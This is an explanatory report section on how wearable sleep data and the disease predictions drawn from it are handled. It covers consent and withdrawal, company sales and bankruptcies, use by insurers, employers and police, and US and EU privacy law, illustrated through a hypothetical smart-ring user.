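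The company would also need to ask for more than one permission, because a single "I agree" button can't record that a user accepts some uses and refuses others. Palmer might let the company calculate a score but not share it, or look for treatable sleep apnoea but not for dementia.

### Not wanting to know

Some people prefer not to learn about a disease they may develop, especially if no treatment can prevent it. The clearest evidence comes from Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Since 1993, people with an affected parent have been able to take a genetic test that shows with near certainty whether they carry the mutation. In most countries with available figures, fewer than a quarter of people at risk have taken it. Some may have avoided the test because of cost or fear of discrimination, but many have said they would rather live with the uncertainty.

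Learning about a risk is not always harmful. In a 2009 trial, Robert Green and colleagues tested 162 healthy adults, all of whom had a parent with Alzheimer's disease, for a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. They told only some participants their results. Over the following year, those who were told did not differ significantly in anxiety or depression from those who weren't. However, the participants had volunteered to be tested and received counselling, so the trial doesn't show how someone would react to an unexpected notice in a sleep app.

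A score from a wearable would also be much less certain than a Huntington's test. In the earlier example with a rare disease, about 96% of the customers flagged by a fairly good model never fell ill, so Palmer could spend years worrying about an illness she will never have.

If a smart ring user doesn't want to know her dementia risk, hiding the score from her doesn't fully solve the problem, because a leak or a sale could still pass it to others. To respect her wish, the ring company would have to avoid calculating the score.

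The company would also have to ask all its customers before running the model, because offering a dementia report only to those with high scores would reveal the result. It would need to keep the prediction out of the app's other features too, since a chatbot that suddenly recommends memory exercises could reveal it.

### The case for broad consent

A company or research institute can instead ask for broad consent, which covers a general type of future use, such as health research, without naming each study. Researchers often defend this approach because they can't know in advance which questions the data will help answer.

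The UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 volunteers on this basis between 2006 and 2010. Chen and colleagues later used its wrist recordings to look for links between sleep and 1,049 health outcomes. Asking nearly 100,000 people to consent to the study of each outcome would have been impractical, and a list of the outcomes would have told them little.

Repeated requests also lose people who don't object but never reply. If 86% of participants agree to each request, and each answer is independent of the others, 47% will agree to all five requests. In practice, the same people would tend to answer every time, so the loss would be smaller. But those who stop answering may be older, sicker or busier than the rest, which would make the data less representative.

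The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), an opinion article, argues for laws that regulate particular uses of brain data. It says such laws would protect basic researchers without halting science. They could also leave customers with fewer decisions to make, because a ban on a harmful use protects even people who never read the consent form.

The UK Biobank is an imperfect model for a ring company, though, because its volunteers joined to support health research, whereas Palmer bought a ring to track her sleep. A committee also reviews what researchers want to do with the Biobank's data. People who give broad consent have to trust whoever makes the later decisions, and a company that profits from new health features has more reason to approve them than an independent committee does.

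### Does asking separately work?

Companies can ask for research consent separately and still have most customers agree. 23andMe, which sells DNA tests, let customers use its service without joining its research programme, and it reported for years that about 80% chose to join. That figure weakens the argument that a separate question would make research impossible, though it doesn't show that customers understood what they had agreed to.

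Some makers of EEG devices also separate these decisions. Neurable, which develops EEG headphones, distinguishes consenting to the use of health data from accepting its terms of service. Neurosity's *Privacy policy* describes a voluntary research programme that users can leave through the app. Neither example shows how many people join or whether they understand the choice better than Muse's customers did.

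Evidence on asking people again for consent comes mainly from medical research. Evette Ludman and colleagues reported in 2010 that they had asked 1,340 participants in an existing US study for permission to put their data into a federal genetic database, and 1,159 (86%) agreed. The researchers then interviewed 365 of those who agreed. Of these, 90% said it was very or somewhat important to have been asked, and two thirds said that being notified without being asked would have been unacceptable.

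Asking participants to consent again can work when they know the researchers and have time to answer. A smart-ring company that asked through an app notification would probably get fewer considered replies. Many users would tap whichever button let them see last night's sleep score, and the result could depend as much on the screen's design as on their views.

More detailed choices may not make people more willing to take part, either. In a 2017 experiment, Saskia Sanderson and colleagues described one of three hypothetical research databases to each of 13,000 patients from US health systems. One version let participants choose which kinds of research could use their data, while the other two asked for broad consent. About 66% were willing to join overall, with no meaningful difference between the versions. Only about 16% of the people invited had answered the survey, and they weren't being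 asked to join a real database. Still, the result gives little reason to prefer either kind of consent for the sake of participation. The better reason to offer Palmer a separate choice is that she may want to refuse some uses and accept others.

### Withdrawing after a model has learned

Palmer can withdraw consent and have her recordings deleted, but deleting them doesn't change a model already trained on them. The company can remove her figure from an average if it knows the figure and the size of the group. It can't remove the effect of her recordings from a neural network in the same way, because each training step depends on the steps before it.

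A model with a single adjustable number shows why. The number starts at 0, and with each person's data it moves halfway towards that person's value. Palmer's value is 8, and the next two customers' values are 4 and 6:

| | Start | After Palmer (8) | After the second customer (4) | After the third customer (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Palmer | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Without Palmer | 0 | – | 2 | 4 |

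Palmer's data moved the number by 4. If the company subtracts 4 from the finished model, it gets 1, but a model that never used her data would have ended at 4, because her data also changed how far the number moved for the two customers after her. In a real network with millions of weights and many passes through the data, these effects depend on each other in far too many ways to undo by subtraction.

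The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without her data. Bradbury calls removing the influence of data from a trained model extremely difficult, but retraining a small model can take little computing. SleepFM's two training stages took less than a day in total. A company with a model of that size could retrain it every few months and leave out everyone who had withdrawn since the last version. Retraining a model as large as those behind chatbots would take far more computing. Developers can reduce the amount by dividing customers into groups and training a separate model on each, so that a withdrawal requires retraining only one model, though each model then has less data to learn from.

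Retraining works only if the company can still find Palmer's recordings. If it removed her name and destroyed the code that linked the file to her account, it may not be able to tell which nights were hers. De-identification can therefore make withdrawal harder. Keeping the code would solve this but would also make it easier for someone inside the company to connect her name to the file.

For most people who withdraw, the influence their data still has on the model is probably tiny. Its effect on privacy depends on whether the model reveals who was in the training data, which the ECG experiments could not determine. But many people withdraw because they don't want to contribute to a product, and the company can't meet that wish by deleting only the recording.

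### When the company changes hands

Palmer agreed to share her data with one company, but another may hold them later. Oura's and WHOOP's policies both allow for this. A buyer of the whole business would normally want the working accounts, with names, payment details and recordings together, so de-identification would not protect customers.

Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, announced in 2019 that it would buy the fitness tracker company Fitbit, and completed the $2.1 billion purchase in January 2021. Before approving the deal, the European Commission required Google to keep European users' Fitbit health data separate from its advertising data for ten years and not to use them for Google Ads. Google also had to let these users decide whether its other services could use the data. The advertising limit did not cover training health models. Google later required Fitbit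 users, including people who had never agreed to deal with Google, to move to Google accounts or stop using the service.

Bankruptcy gives customers even less control over who buys their data. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with genetic data from about 15 million customers. The company had warned in its privacy policy that it might sell personal information if it went bankrupt. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million. More than two dozen US states sued, arguing that the company needed each customer's express consent to sell the data, but the court approved the sale to TTAM in June 2025.

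TTAM, which bought 23andMe, promised to keep the company's existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. About 1.9 million people had asked for deletion by the time of the sale. If a smart-ring company failed, its customers might also be able to delete their data, but a buyer could still acquire any disease model the company had trained on their sleep data before they asked for deletion.

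## How insurers, employers and others can use a predicted risk

Anyone who obtains Ruth Palmer's predicted disease risk could use it to decide what to charge her, whether to hire her or what to advertise to her. There is no well-documented case of an insurer or employer using a disease forecast from sleep recordings against someone. The known harms come from similar practices, such as an employer rejecting an applicant over illnesses he didn't have yet. But life insurers already collect sleep data, so this use of forecasts could spread quickly if they began using that data to set premiums.

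### Health insurers

A US health insurer could receive Palmer's score if it supplied her ring or she agreed to share her data. If she bought insurance for herself or worked for a small company, the insurer could not use the score to refuse her or charge her more. *Genetic Discrimination*, a guide from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, explains that under the Affordable Care Act insurers must accept all applicants and may vary premiums only by a few factors, such as age and area.

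Tobacco use is another of those factors, and federal law lets insurers charge smokers up to 50% more. An insurer with wearable data might therefore use a model like SensorFM to question what a customer wrote about smoking on the application. SensorFM's estimates of who smokes were much better than those based on demographic facts.

An insurer can base the price of a large employer's plan on the workforce's past medical costs. It can't charge one worker more because of that worker's health, except through the rewards of a wellness programme. Short-term plans are exempt from most of these rules and can reject people who are ill.

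### Life, disability and long-term-care insurers

These insurers may generally ask about an applicant's health and set the price based on it, within limits set mostly by state law. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), a federal law from 2008, does not apply to them. It stops health insurers and most employers from using genetic information, which means genetic tests and family medical history, so it does not cover a pulse recording. The Jackson Laboratory, a genetics research institute, lists common blood tests such as cholesterol as also outside the law.

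The law can therefore treat two predictions of the same disease differently. If Palmer lived in the United States, GINA would stop her employer from using a gene test that showed a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it would not apply if a model predicted the same risk from her sleep. A life insurer could use either prediction in many states, although some states restrict life insurers' use of genetic information.

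An insurer might learn of a prediction even if the ring company shares nothing. Life insurers commonly ask applicants for permission to read their medical records. If Palmer's ring warned her about sleep apnoea and her doctor recorded the warning, the insurer could read it. The insurer might also ask about such warnings on the application form, and might later refuse to pay a claim if she gave a false answer.

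Colorado's new law on automated decisions covers insurance and employment, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). From January 2027, companies must tell people before using an automated system in an important decision and explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days, National Law Review reports. In some circumstances, people can also correct their data and ask for a human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. It has separate provisions for insurers that already comply with Colorado's rules on unfair insurance practices, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. These duties would help Palmer find out that a sleep score had counted against her, but they don't forbid insurers to use one.

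### Sleep data in return for rewards

John Hancock, a US life insurer, runs a programme called Vitality that gives customers points for exercise, medical check-ups and tracking their sleep. Michigan Public's *Spin to win* (2026) reports that customers who join can save up to 25% on premiums, depending on the version they choose. Budhraja (2026), writing for the wearable-data company Sahha, notes that John Hancock has included Vitality in every policy it has sold since September 2018. The Canadian insurer Manulife offers savings of up to 15% a year through its own version.

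The South African insurer Discovery, which created Vitality, began scoring sleep in May 2026. According to Discovery Vitality's *Getting paid to sleep well* (2026), the score combines wearable data on the length, regularity and quality of sleep with clinical, demographic and lifestyle information. Members who meet a weekly sleep goal earn a reward. Some can also get an Oura ring through the programme, and Moonstone's *Discovery integrates sleep into its health and insurance models* reports that their monthly payments for it depend on whether they meet their sleep goals. Daily Investor reports that Discovery can combine sleep data with data on medical claims, life-insurance claims, spending and driving to build a risk profile of each customer.

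Discovery's announcement describes rewards for sleeping well and no higher premiums for sleeping badly. But Discovery built the score around the link between sleep and the risk of death, and a life insurer needs to estimate that risk to set a price.

### What refusing to share signals

A voluntary discount can raise the price for people who decline it. Suppose a life insurer has 1,000 customers of the same age, in five groups of 200. The groups' expected claims are £200, £300, £400, £500 and £600 per person per year, and sleep data would show who belongs to which group. Without those data, the insurer charges everyone the average, £400.

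The insurer then offers to charge anyone who shares sleep data the expected cost of their own group. Suppose a quarter of each group refuse on principle because they consider their nights private, and the rest share if it saves them money. In the two cheapest groups, 300 people accept. The remaining customers now cost more on average, so the insurer raises their price, which makes sharing worthwhile for the middle group too:

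| | People who share | Price for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | 0 | £400 |
| After the two cheapest groups respond | 300 | £464 |
| After the middle group responds | 450 | £482 |

The process stops there because the remaining customers who are willing to share would have to pay at least £500 if they did. If nobody refused on principle, the process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the most expensive group was left.

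Palmer sleeps well and belongs to the cheapest group, but she refuses on principle to share her data. She pays £282 more than she would if she shared it, and £82 more than before the offer, although her health hasn't changed. Of the 550 customers who don't share, 400 (73%) are in the two most expensive groups, compared with 40% of all customers. The insurer therefore has a statistical reason to treat refusal as a sign of higher risk, even though this is wrong in Palmer's case.

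Real programmes don't match prices to risk this closely, and many customers don't know how their sleep would affect their price. If a programme made its members healthier, the insurer would pay fewer claims, so the discount could cost other customers nothing.

### Do rewards make people healthier?

John Hancock's chief executive, Brooks Tingle, told a congressional subcommittee in 2025 that Vitality members take twice as many steps a day as the average American, and that about half of the members with high blood pressure brought it into a healthy range within a year. But people who already walk a lot may be more likely to join, and some high readings fall without treatment because blood pressure varies. Samir Sinha, a specialist in ageing, told NPR that there isn't yet enough evidence that such programmes help people live longer. Discovery's figure of "up to a 24% lower risk of mortality"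 is an association between better sleep and survival, so it doesn't show that paying people to sleep more would save lives.

Two large randomised trials of workplace wellness programmes found little benefit. Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif randomly chose which of nearly 5,000 employees at the University of Illinois would be offered a programme. They reported in 2019 that it had no significant effect on medical spending and almost none on health behaviour. Employees who chose to take part already had lower medical costs before the programme began than those who did not. In the same year, Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker reported on a trial at a US warehouse retailer with about 33,000 workers. After 18 months, workers at sites with the programme were more likely to say they exercised and managed their weight, but their blood pressure, cholesterol and medical spending were not significantly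 different.

Rewards tied to a device may work better, at least for exercise. A 2018 study by the research institute RAND Europe examined more than 400,000 Vitality members. Some had an Apple Watch that cost them more in months when they exercised less, and they recorded 34% more active days than members who received only the ordinary rewards. Vitality commissioned the study, and members chose whether to take the watch, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The result may also not apply to sleep, because people have much less control over how much they sleep than over how much they exercise.

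The Illinois result supports the concern in the insurance example. If a discount mainly attracts people who were already healthy, it sorts customers by risk but does little to reduce it.

### The insurers' argument

Insurers object that customers who conceal a known risk raise the price for everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people each buy £100,000 of life insurance for a year, and four are likely to die. The insurer needs £400 from each person to pay the claims. Twenty more people buy the same insurance because they got a warning of heart disease from their rings, and each has a 3% chance of dying that year. If they conceal the warning, expected claims rise by £60,000 and the insurer has to charge everyone about £451. Some healthy customers may then give up their insurance, which pushes the price up again.

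Genetic tests provide some evidence that this happens. Emily Oster and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with the Huntington's mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term-care insurance. In Robert Green's trial of Alzheimer's gene testing, Cathleen Zick and colleagues found that participants who learned they had the higher-risk variant were almost six times as likely to change their long-term-care insurance as those who weren't told their result. But in an earlier study, Zick and colleagues found that women with a mutation linked to breast cancer did not buy more life insurance.

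Customers have less to gain by hiding a wearable's forecast, because it is much less certain. The argument also applies only to risks that customers know about. Palmer can't take advantage of a dementia score she has never seen, so the danger of concealment doesn't justify an insurer getting that score from her ring company.

An insurer could reply that people should pay according to their risk, whether or not they know what it is, and that competitors who use such scores will attract the healthiest customers. Both arguments support pricing by health in general. Americans have rejected such pricing for most health insurance, where high prices could leave sick people without treatment, but largely accept it for life insurance.

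### Insurance under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess people's risk or set their premiums for life and health insurance. Requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight are due to apply to these systems from December 2027. The classification doesn't ban the use of predicted disease risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the category broadly. A system qualifies if it helps decide whether to insure someone, on what terms or at what price. The category includes long-term-care insurance, accident and sickness insurance, and life insurance that pays off a loan. It excludes systems that only check whether a claim is valid, so an insurer could use a model to question a disability claim without meeting the high-risk rules. An insurer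 that gave a premium discount for a good AI-calculated sleep score would probably be covered, but this is less clear if the reward were only a coffee voucher.

The rules could also apply to a smart ring company that never intended to serve insurers. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that a health-prediction tool could count as high-risk if its results might foreseeably reach an insurer's pricing staff. A company could reduce the chance of this classification by clearly excluding use in insurance pricing in its terms, marketing and other documents.

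Insurers and their supervisors are still arguing about which models the high-risk category should include. In July 2026, EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, sent the Commission its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). GLMs and GAMs are traditional statistical formulas that add up the effects of factors such as age and smoking. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) had supported an earlier EIOPA letter asking for clarification. If the exclusion were broad, an insurer might be able to put a sleep score calculated by a neural network into a traditional formula and treat the formula as outside the high-risk rules.

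### Employers and wellness programmes

An employer might obtain health predictions by giving workers smart rings through a wellness programme, requiring them to wear a device or inferring the predictions from a team dashboard. Many large US employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, so they could save money by avoiding people who are likely to become ill. Brown (2026) argues in *Predictive Health Discrimination* that these savings and the hope of higher productivity are encouraging employers to monitor workers' predicted health, and that older workers are especially vulnerable.

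The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits how employers collect wearable data. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, explained these limits in *Wearables in the Workplace* (2024). Requiring a worker to wear a device that records heart rate or brain activity may count as a medical examination. An employer can require such an examination only for a few reasons, such as a specific need related to the job or a federal safety rule. A voluntary wellness programme may also collect health data if the programme is reasonably designed to promote health. The employer must keep the data confidential, in files separate from ordinary personnel records.

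A programme may not be truly voluntary if refusing is expensive. Health-insurance law allows employers to offer rewards worth up to 30% of the cost of coverage for meeting health targets. The EEOC adopted a similar limit under disability law in 2016, as NHGRI describes. A federal court ruled that the agency had not justified the figure, and the limit lapsed at the start of 2019, leaving employers without a clear number to follow.

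Employers also face limits on how they use the data. The EEOC gave two hypothetical examples of what could be illegal discrimination. In one, an employer infers a worker's pregnancy from heart rate, fatigue or temperature and then fires her. In the other, an employer predicts menopause from heart-rate variability and skin temperature and refuses to promote the worker.

The EEOC removed this guidance from its website in early 2025, along with its documents on AI in hiring, as Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) found that the AI pages were still missing in March 2026, and that the agency's chair had not listed AI among her priorities. The guidance only explained existing law, so employers' obligations have not changed. But workers may find it harder to learn their rights, and the agency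 may be less likely to enforce them.

Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour are high-risk. The Commission's draft excludes systems that employers use purely for medical or safety reasons. A transport company that used a headband only to warn drowsy drivers would therefore fall outside this category, but it would not if it also used the readings to judge their performance.

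### A job refused over future illness

In *Ronald Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway* (2019), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, considered a case of discrimination based on predicted risk. The railway refused to hire Ronald Shell solely because it believed his obesity made him too likely to develop conditions that could suddenly incapacitate him at work. According to National Law Review's *Can an Employer Refuse to Hire an Employee*, the conditions were sleep apnoea, diabetes and heart disease. Researchers have trained models to predict or detect all three from wearable or sleep-laboratory data.

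The court ruled against Shell because the ADA protects people whom an employer regards as "having" an impairment, which the court held means having one now. JD Supra reports that other federal appeals courts have reached the same conclusion, while the EEOC took the opposite view.

A worker's legal protection can therefore depend on whether a model detects a disease or forecasts one. If an employer fires Palmer because a model indicates that she has sleep apnoea, disability law may protect her even if the model is wrong, because the employer regards her as having it. If the model instead indicates that she will probably develop apnoea in five years, she may have no protection.

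| Basis of the decision | US employer | US life insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Gene test showing a raised future risk | Forbidden by GINA, if the employer has at least 15 workers | Allowed in many states |
| Wearable estimate of a present illness | Disability law may protect the worker | Generally allowed |
| Wearable forecast of a future illness | Several appeals courts have found no protection under the ADA | Generally allowed |

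In 2001 the EEOC sued the same railway for secretly testing employees' genes for a rare inherited condition that can cause carpal tunnel syndrome, and the two sides settled in 2002. GINA now forbids such tests, but Congress has passed no similar law for predictions from other kinds of data.

An employer that predicts disease risk from improperly collected medical data could still break the ADA's rules on examinations and confidentiality. State law may add protection. California's disability law, for instance, covers some existing conditions that aren't disabling yet but may become so.

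Some legal scholars want Congress to extend the ADA to people whom an employer expects to become disabled. Professional sports teams may use AI to predict players' injuries, and Atwood (2025), in *Predicting the Future*, recommends that players' unions negotiate limits on such predictions. Few other workers have unions with as much bargaining power.

### Advertisers and data brokers

Advertisers can use health data even without a precise risk score. A list of people who probably sleep badly would be valuable to companies that sell mattresses, sleeping pills or treatments for apnoea. Such a list could help someone find treatment, but a dishonest seller could also use it to identify people who are ill and anxious.

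In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, accused the prescription-discount company GoodRx of sharing information about users' medications and health conditions with Facebook and Google for advertising. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. The same year, Joanne Kim of Duke University reported that 11 data brokers were willing to sell information about Americans' mental health, some of it with names and addresses.

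The closest known example of brokers supplying insurers involves cars. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported on Kenn Dahl, whose car insurance cost had risen by 21%. General Motors had collected data about trips in his car, and the broker LexisNexis had compiled the data into a report for insurers. The FTC later banned General Motors for five years from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies. No comparable case involving sleep recordings has become public, but a smart ring company could technically supply data to a broker in the same way.

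The Fair Credit Reporting Act may apply when a US broker sells information for decisions about insurance, credit or jobs. It gives people the right to see and dispute their file, and generally requires their consent before the broker shares medical information for these purposes. The act's definition of medical information explicitly includes a person's "future" health, unlike the ADA's definition of disability. The act doesn't cover most advertising, where the main limits are privacy laws on selling health data.

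### Police and courts

Police and lawyers have used wearable data to establish past events. In 2015 Richard Dabate of Connecticut told police that an intruder had shot his wife, Connie, shortly after she came home. Her Fitbit had recorded her moving around for about an hour after the time he gave for the shooting, and a jury convicted him of murder in 2022. In a Canadian injury case in 2014, lawyers planned to use their own client's Fitbit data to show that an accident had left her less active than other people her age.

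These cases used records of movement, but a disease prediction could also be used as evidence. Suppose Palmer's ring warned her that she might have sleep apnoea, she ignored the warning, and she later fell asleep while driving and injured someone. The injured person's lawyer could use the warning to argue that she knew she might be unsafe to drive, even if the warning was mistaken. In a custody dispute, one parent might seek the other's predicted risk of depression, although a judge could reject it as unreliable or irrelevant.

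In the United States, police usually need a warrant to search someone's own phone. The rules for data on a company's servers are less settled. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company, but it has not decided whether the same protection covers heart or sleep data. Civil cases don't require a warrant, and a lawyer can ask a court to order a person to hand over relevant data. If a wearable maker doesn't promise to tell users about government requests, its customers may not learn of one in time to challenge it.

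## How privacy law treats de-identified data and inferred disease risk

If privacy law stops applying once a smart-ring company removes a customer's name from her recordings, the company can sell them without asking her. If a model then predicts that she will develop dementia, the law protects that prediction most strongly when it counts as health data. In the United States, whether the law still covers the nameless recordings and whether the prediction counts as health data both depend on who holds the data and where the customer lives. The European Union has one main privacy law, but the same nameless file can be personal data for one company and not for another.

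Companies have a strong incentive to remove names. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of removing them as legal rather than technical, because the law regulates data that identify a person.

### One heart rate, inside and outside HIPAA

HIPAA applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their bills, and firms that handle patient data for any of them. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that HIPAA does not apply to a device maker that sells directly to consumers unless one of those organisations is involved in handling the data.

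Suppose Palmer moves to Seattle, and one night her ring records a heart rate of 54. That reading can gain and lose HIPAA's protection as copies of it move:

| Where the reading is | Does HIPAA apply? |
|---|---|
| In Palmer's retail account with the ring company | No |
| In her hospital file, after she shows the reading to her doctor | Yes, but only to the hospital's copy |
| On the ring company's servers, under a contract to monitor the hospital's patients | Yes |
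| In a fitness app to which Palmer asked the hospital to send her file | No, once the app has it |
| In a research file that the hospital has de-identified | No |

If a data broker obtains the research file, HIPAA doesn't forbid the broker to look for Palmer's name, though a contract or another law might. HIPAA applies again if the hospital itself re-identifies the record.

HIPAA does not require a smart-ring company to follow the Safe Harbor method or consult an expert before it calls its retail customers' data "de-identified". Any legal limit on using that term must come from consumer-protection law or state law.

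### Broken promises and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the law that gives it this power doesn't require a company to publish a privacy policy or let customers see, correct or delete their data. Many of the FTC's privacy cases therefore start from a company's broken promise. In 2021 the FTC settled with Flo Health, which had promised to keep health data from its period-tracking app private but sent information about users' pregnancies and periods to Facebook, Google and others.

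The FTC's 2023 case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, shows that some forms of name removal do little to hide people's identities. BetterHelp "hashed" customers' email addresses, using a formula to turn each one into a string of characters, before uploading them to Facebook for advertising. Facebook could still recognise customers who were also its users by applying the same formula to its users' addresses and looking for matching strings. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million.

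In a 2012 report, the FTC proposed a stricter definition of de-identified data. A company should take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody can reasonably link the data to a person, promise publicly not to try to re-identify it, and bind anyone who receives the data to the same promise. Several states later wrote versions of this test into law.

The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell customers about a breach. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the rule expressly covers sleep-tracking apps. Sharing data without the customer's authorisation counts as a breach, even if no one hacked the company. The FTC first used the rule in 2023 against GoodRx, a prescription-discount company that shared customers' data for advertising, and then against the ovulation-tracking app Premom, which paid a $100,000 penalty. The rule covers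 only health information that identifies someone or could reasonably be used to do so. Neither case tested whether a pulse recording with no name attached meets that condition.

The FTC can also sometimes require a company to destroy a trained model. In 2022 it accused WW, formerly Weight Watchers, of collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms developed with them.

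### Washington's test

The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to protect health data that HIPAA does not cover. Under the act, data are de-identified only if nobody can reasonably use them to infer information about an identifiable consumer or link them to that consumer or their device. A company must also meet conditions similar to the FTC's on safeguards, public promises and contracts.

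The Act contains no list of identifiers to delete. It exempts data de-identified under HIPAA's rules only if the data came from health-care information, such as hospital records. A smart-ring company therefore probably can't avoid the Act by deleting Safe Harbor's 18 identifiers from its retail customers' recordings.

If the data don't pass the test, the company needs consent to collect them, unless they are necessary for a service the customer requested. Accepting general terms of use is not consent. Sharing the data requires a separate consent, with a similar exception. To sell them, the company needs a document signed by the customer that names the buyer, describes the data and the purpose, and expires after a year. It can't refuse service to people who don't sign. But a transfer in a merger or bankruptcy does not count as a sale, so a company in a case like 23andMe's would not have needed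 these signatures.

Customers can sue under the state's consumer-protection law. In February 2025, a Washington resident filed what lawyers described as the first such case, accusing Amazon of collecting location data through software in other companies' apps. The case doesn't concern recordings of the body. Customers who sue must show an injury to their "business or property", which could be hard for Palmer if her only loss is that a stranger knows her predicted risk. The state's attorney general can sue without showing such an injury.

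### One file with two legal statuses in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone who can be identified by means "reasonably likely to be used". Its explanatory text lists cost, time and available technology as factors to consider. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data. Pseudonymised data remain personal for whoever holds the key, but it was less clear whether they are also personal for someone who receives the file without it.

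The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered this in a case that followed the 2017 collapse of Banco Popular Español. The EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) had asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on possible compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not link the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, decided that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their comments. A lower court partly annulled that decision.

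The Court of Justice of the EU overturned the lower court's judgment in EDPS v SRB (*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data are not always personal data from the recipient's perspective. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to inform the people concerned, because that duty depends on whether the original holder could identify them when it collected the data (Clifford Chance, *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB*, 2025).

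If Palmer's ring company sends coded recordings to a partner, the recordings remain personal data for the ring company. They may be anonymous for the partner, in which case Palmer has no right under the GDPR to make the partner delete them. But the partner's inability to identify her doesn't excuse the ring company from telling her about the transfer.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, put its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* out for comment until the end of October 2026. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) reports that the draft takes the same recipient-specific approach. It gives the example of genetic data, where keeping a dataset away from someone's relatives doesn't stop the relatives' DNA from helping to identify that person. Heartbeat recordings raise a similar problem, because a company may refuse to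 sell them to hospitals, but a buyer could still get named ECGs from somewhere else.

Trained models can also count as personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board wrote that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. A company that publishes a model's weights and claims the model is anonymous would therefore need evidence that attacks like membership inference are unlikely to succeed.

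### The proposed new definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. According to the text quoted in Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a possible later recipient could identify the person.

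The part about later recipients could matter when data are resold. Suppose Palmer's ring company sells coded recordings to a start-up that can't identify anyone but plans to resell them to a broker with millions of named heartbeat recordings. Under the Commission's wording, the start-up could argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to its own handling of the file. Existing case law weakens that argument, because data can become personal when a company makes them available to someone who can identify the people in them.

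In February 2026, the regulators EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers not to adopt the change, arguing that it would weaken people's protection and did not match the court's rulings. A compromise text circulated that month suggested that member states would drop the change, and the D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven EU countries, then asked lawmakers to keep it.

On October 21, 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position through the Council of the EU. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that it drops the proposed new definition of personal data, keeps the present one, and adds standards for pseudonymisation. An earlier Council working paper would require the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to specify when pseudonymisation can effectively prevent people other than the original holder from identifying someone, which could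 give companies clearer criteria without a new definition.

The definition could still change. The European Parliament discussed a first draft of its position in July. It is expected to settle that position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article in the German publication netzpolitik.org. The Parliament and Council must then agree on a final text.

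The Council's position would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. According to *AI* (2026) by the Austrian privacy group noyb, companies developing or using AI could generally claim a "legitimate interest" in using personal data without consent, although people could object in some cases. noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and warns that large companies could use old data with virtually no restrictions.

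That warning is probably too strong for health data, because the GDPR protects them separately and a legitimate interest alone isn't enough to use them. The Council supports an exception for using sensitive data in AI development, with added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). But the Commission designed that exception mainly for sensitive data that end up in a training set despite efforts to keep them out. It would poorly suit a company that deliberately trains a dementia model on pulse recordings.

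### Whether a prediction is health data in the United States

HIPAA's definition of health information includes information about a person's future health. If a hospital calculates that Palmer is likely to develop dementia, HIPAA therefore protects the score as it would a diagnosis. HIPAA doesn't apply if her ring company calculates the same score for her retail account.

Washington's definition also covers "past, present, or future" health, and it applies to the ring company. The Act lists vital signs as health data, so Palmer's pulse is protected before anyone analyses it. The Act also protects health facts that a company infers from other information, such as by using machine learning on someone's shopping.

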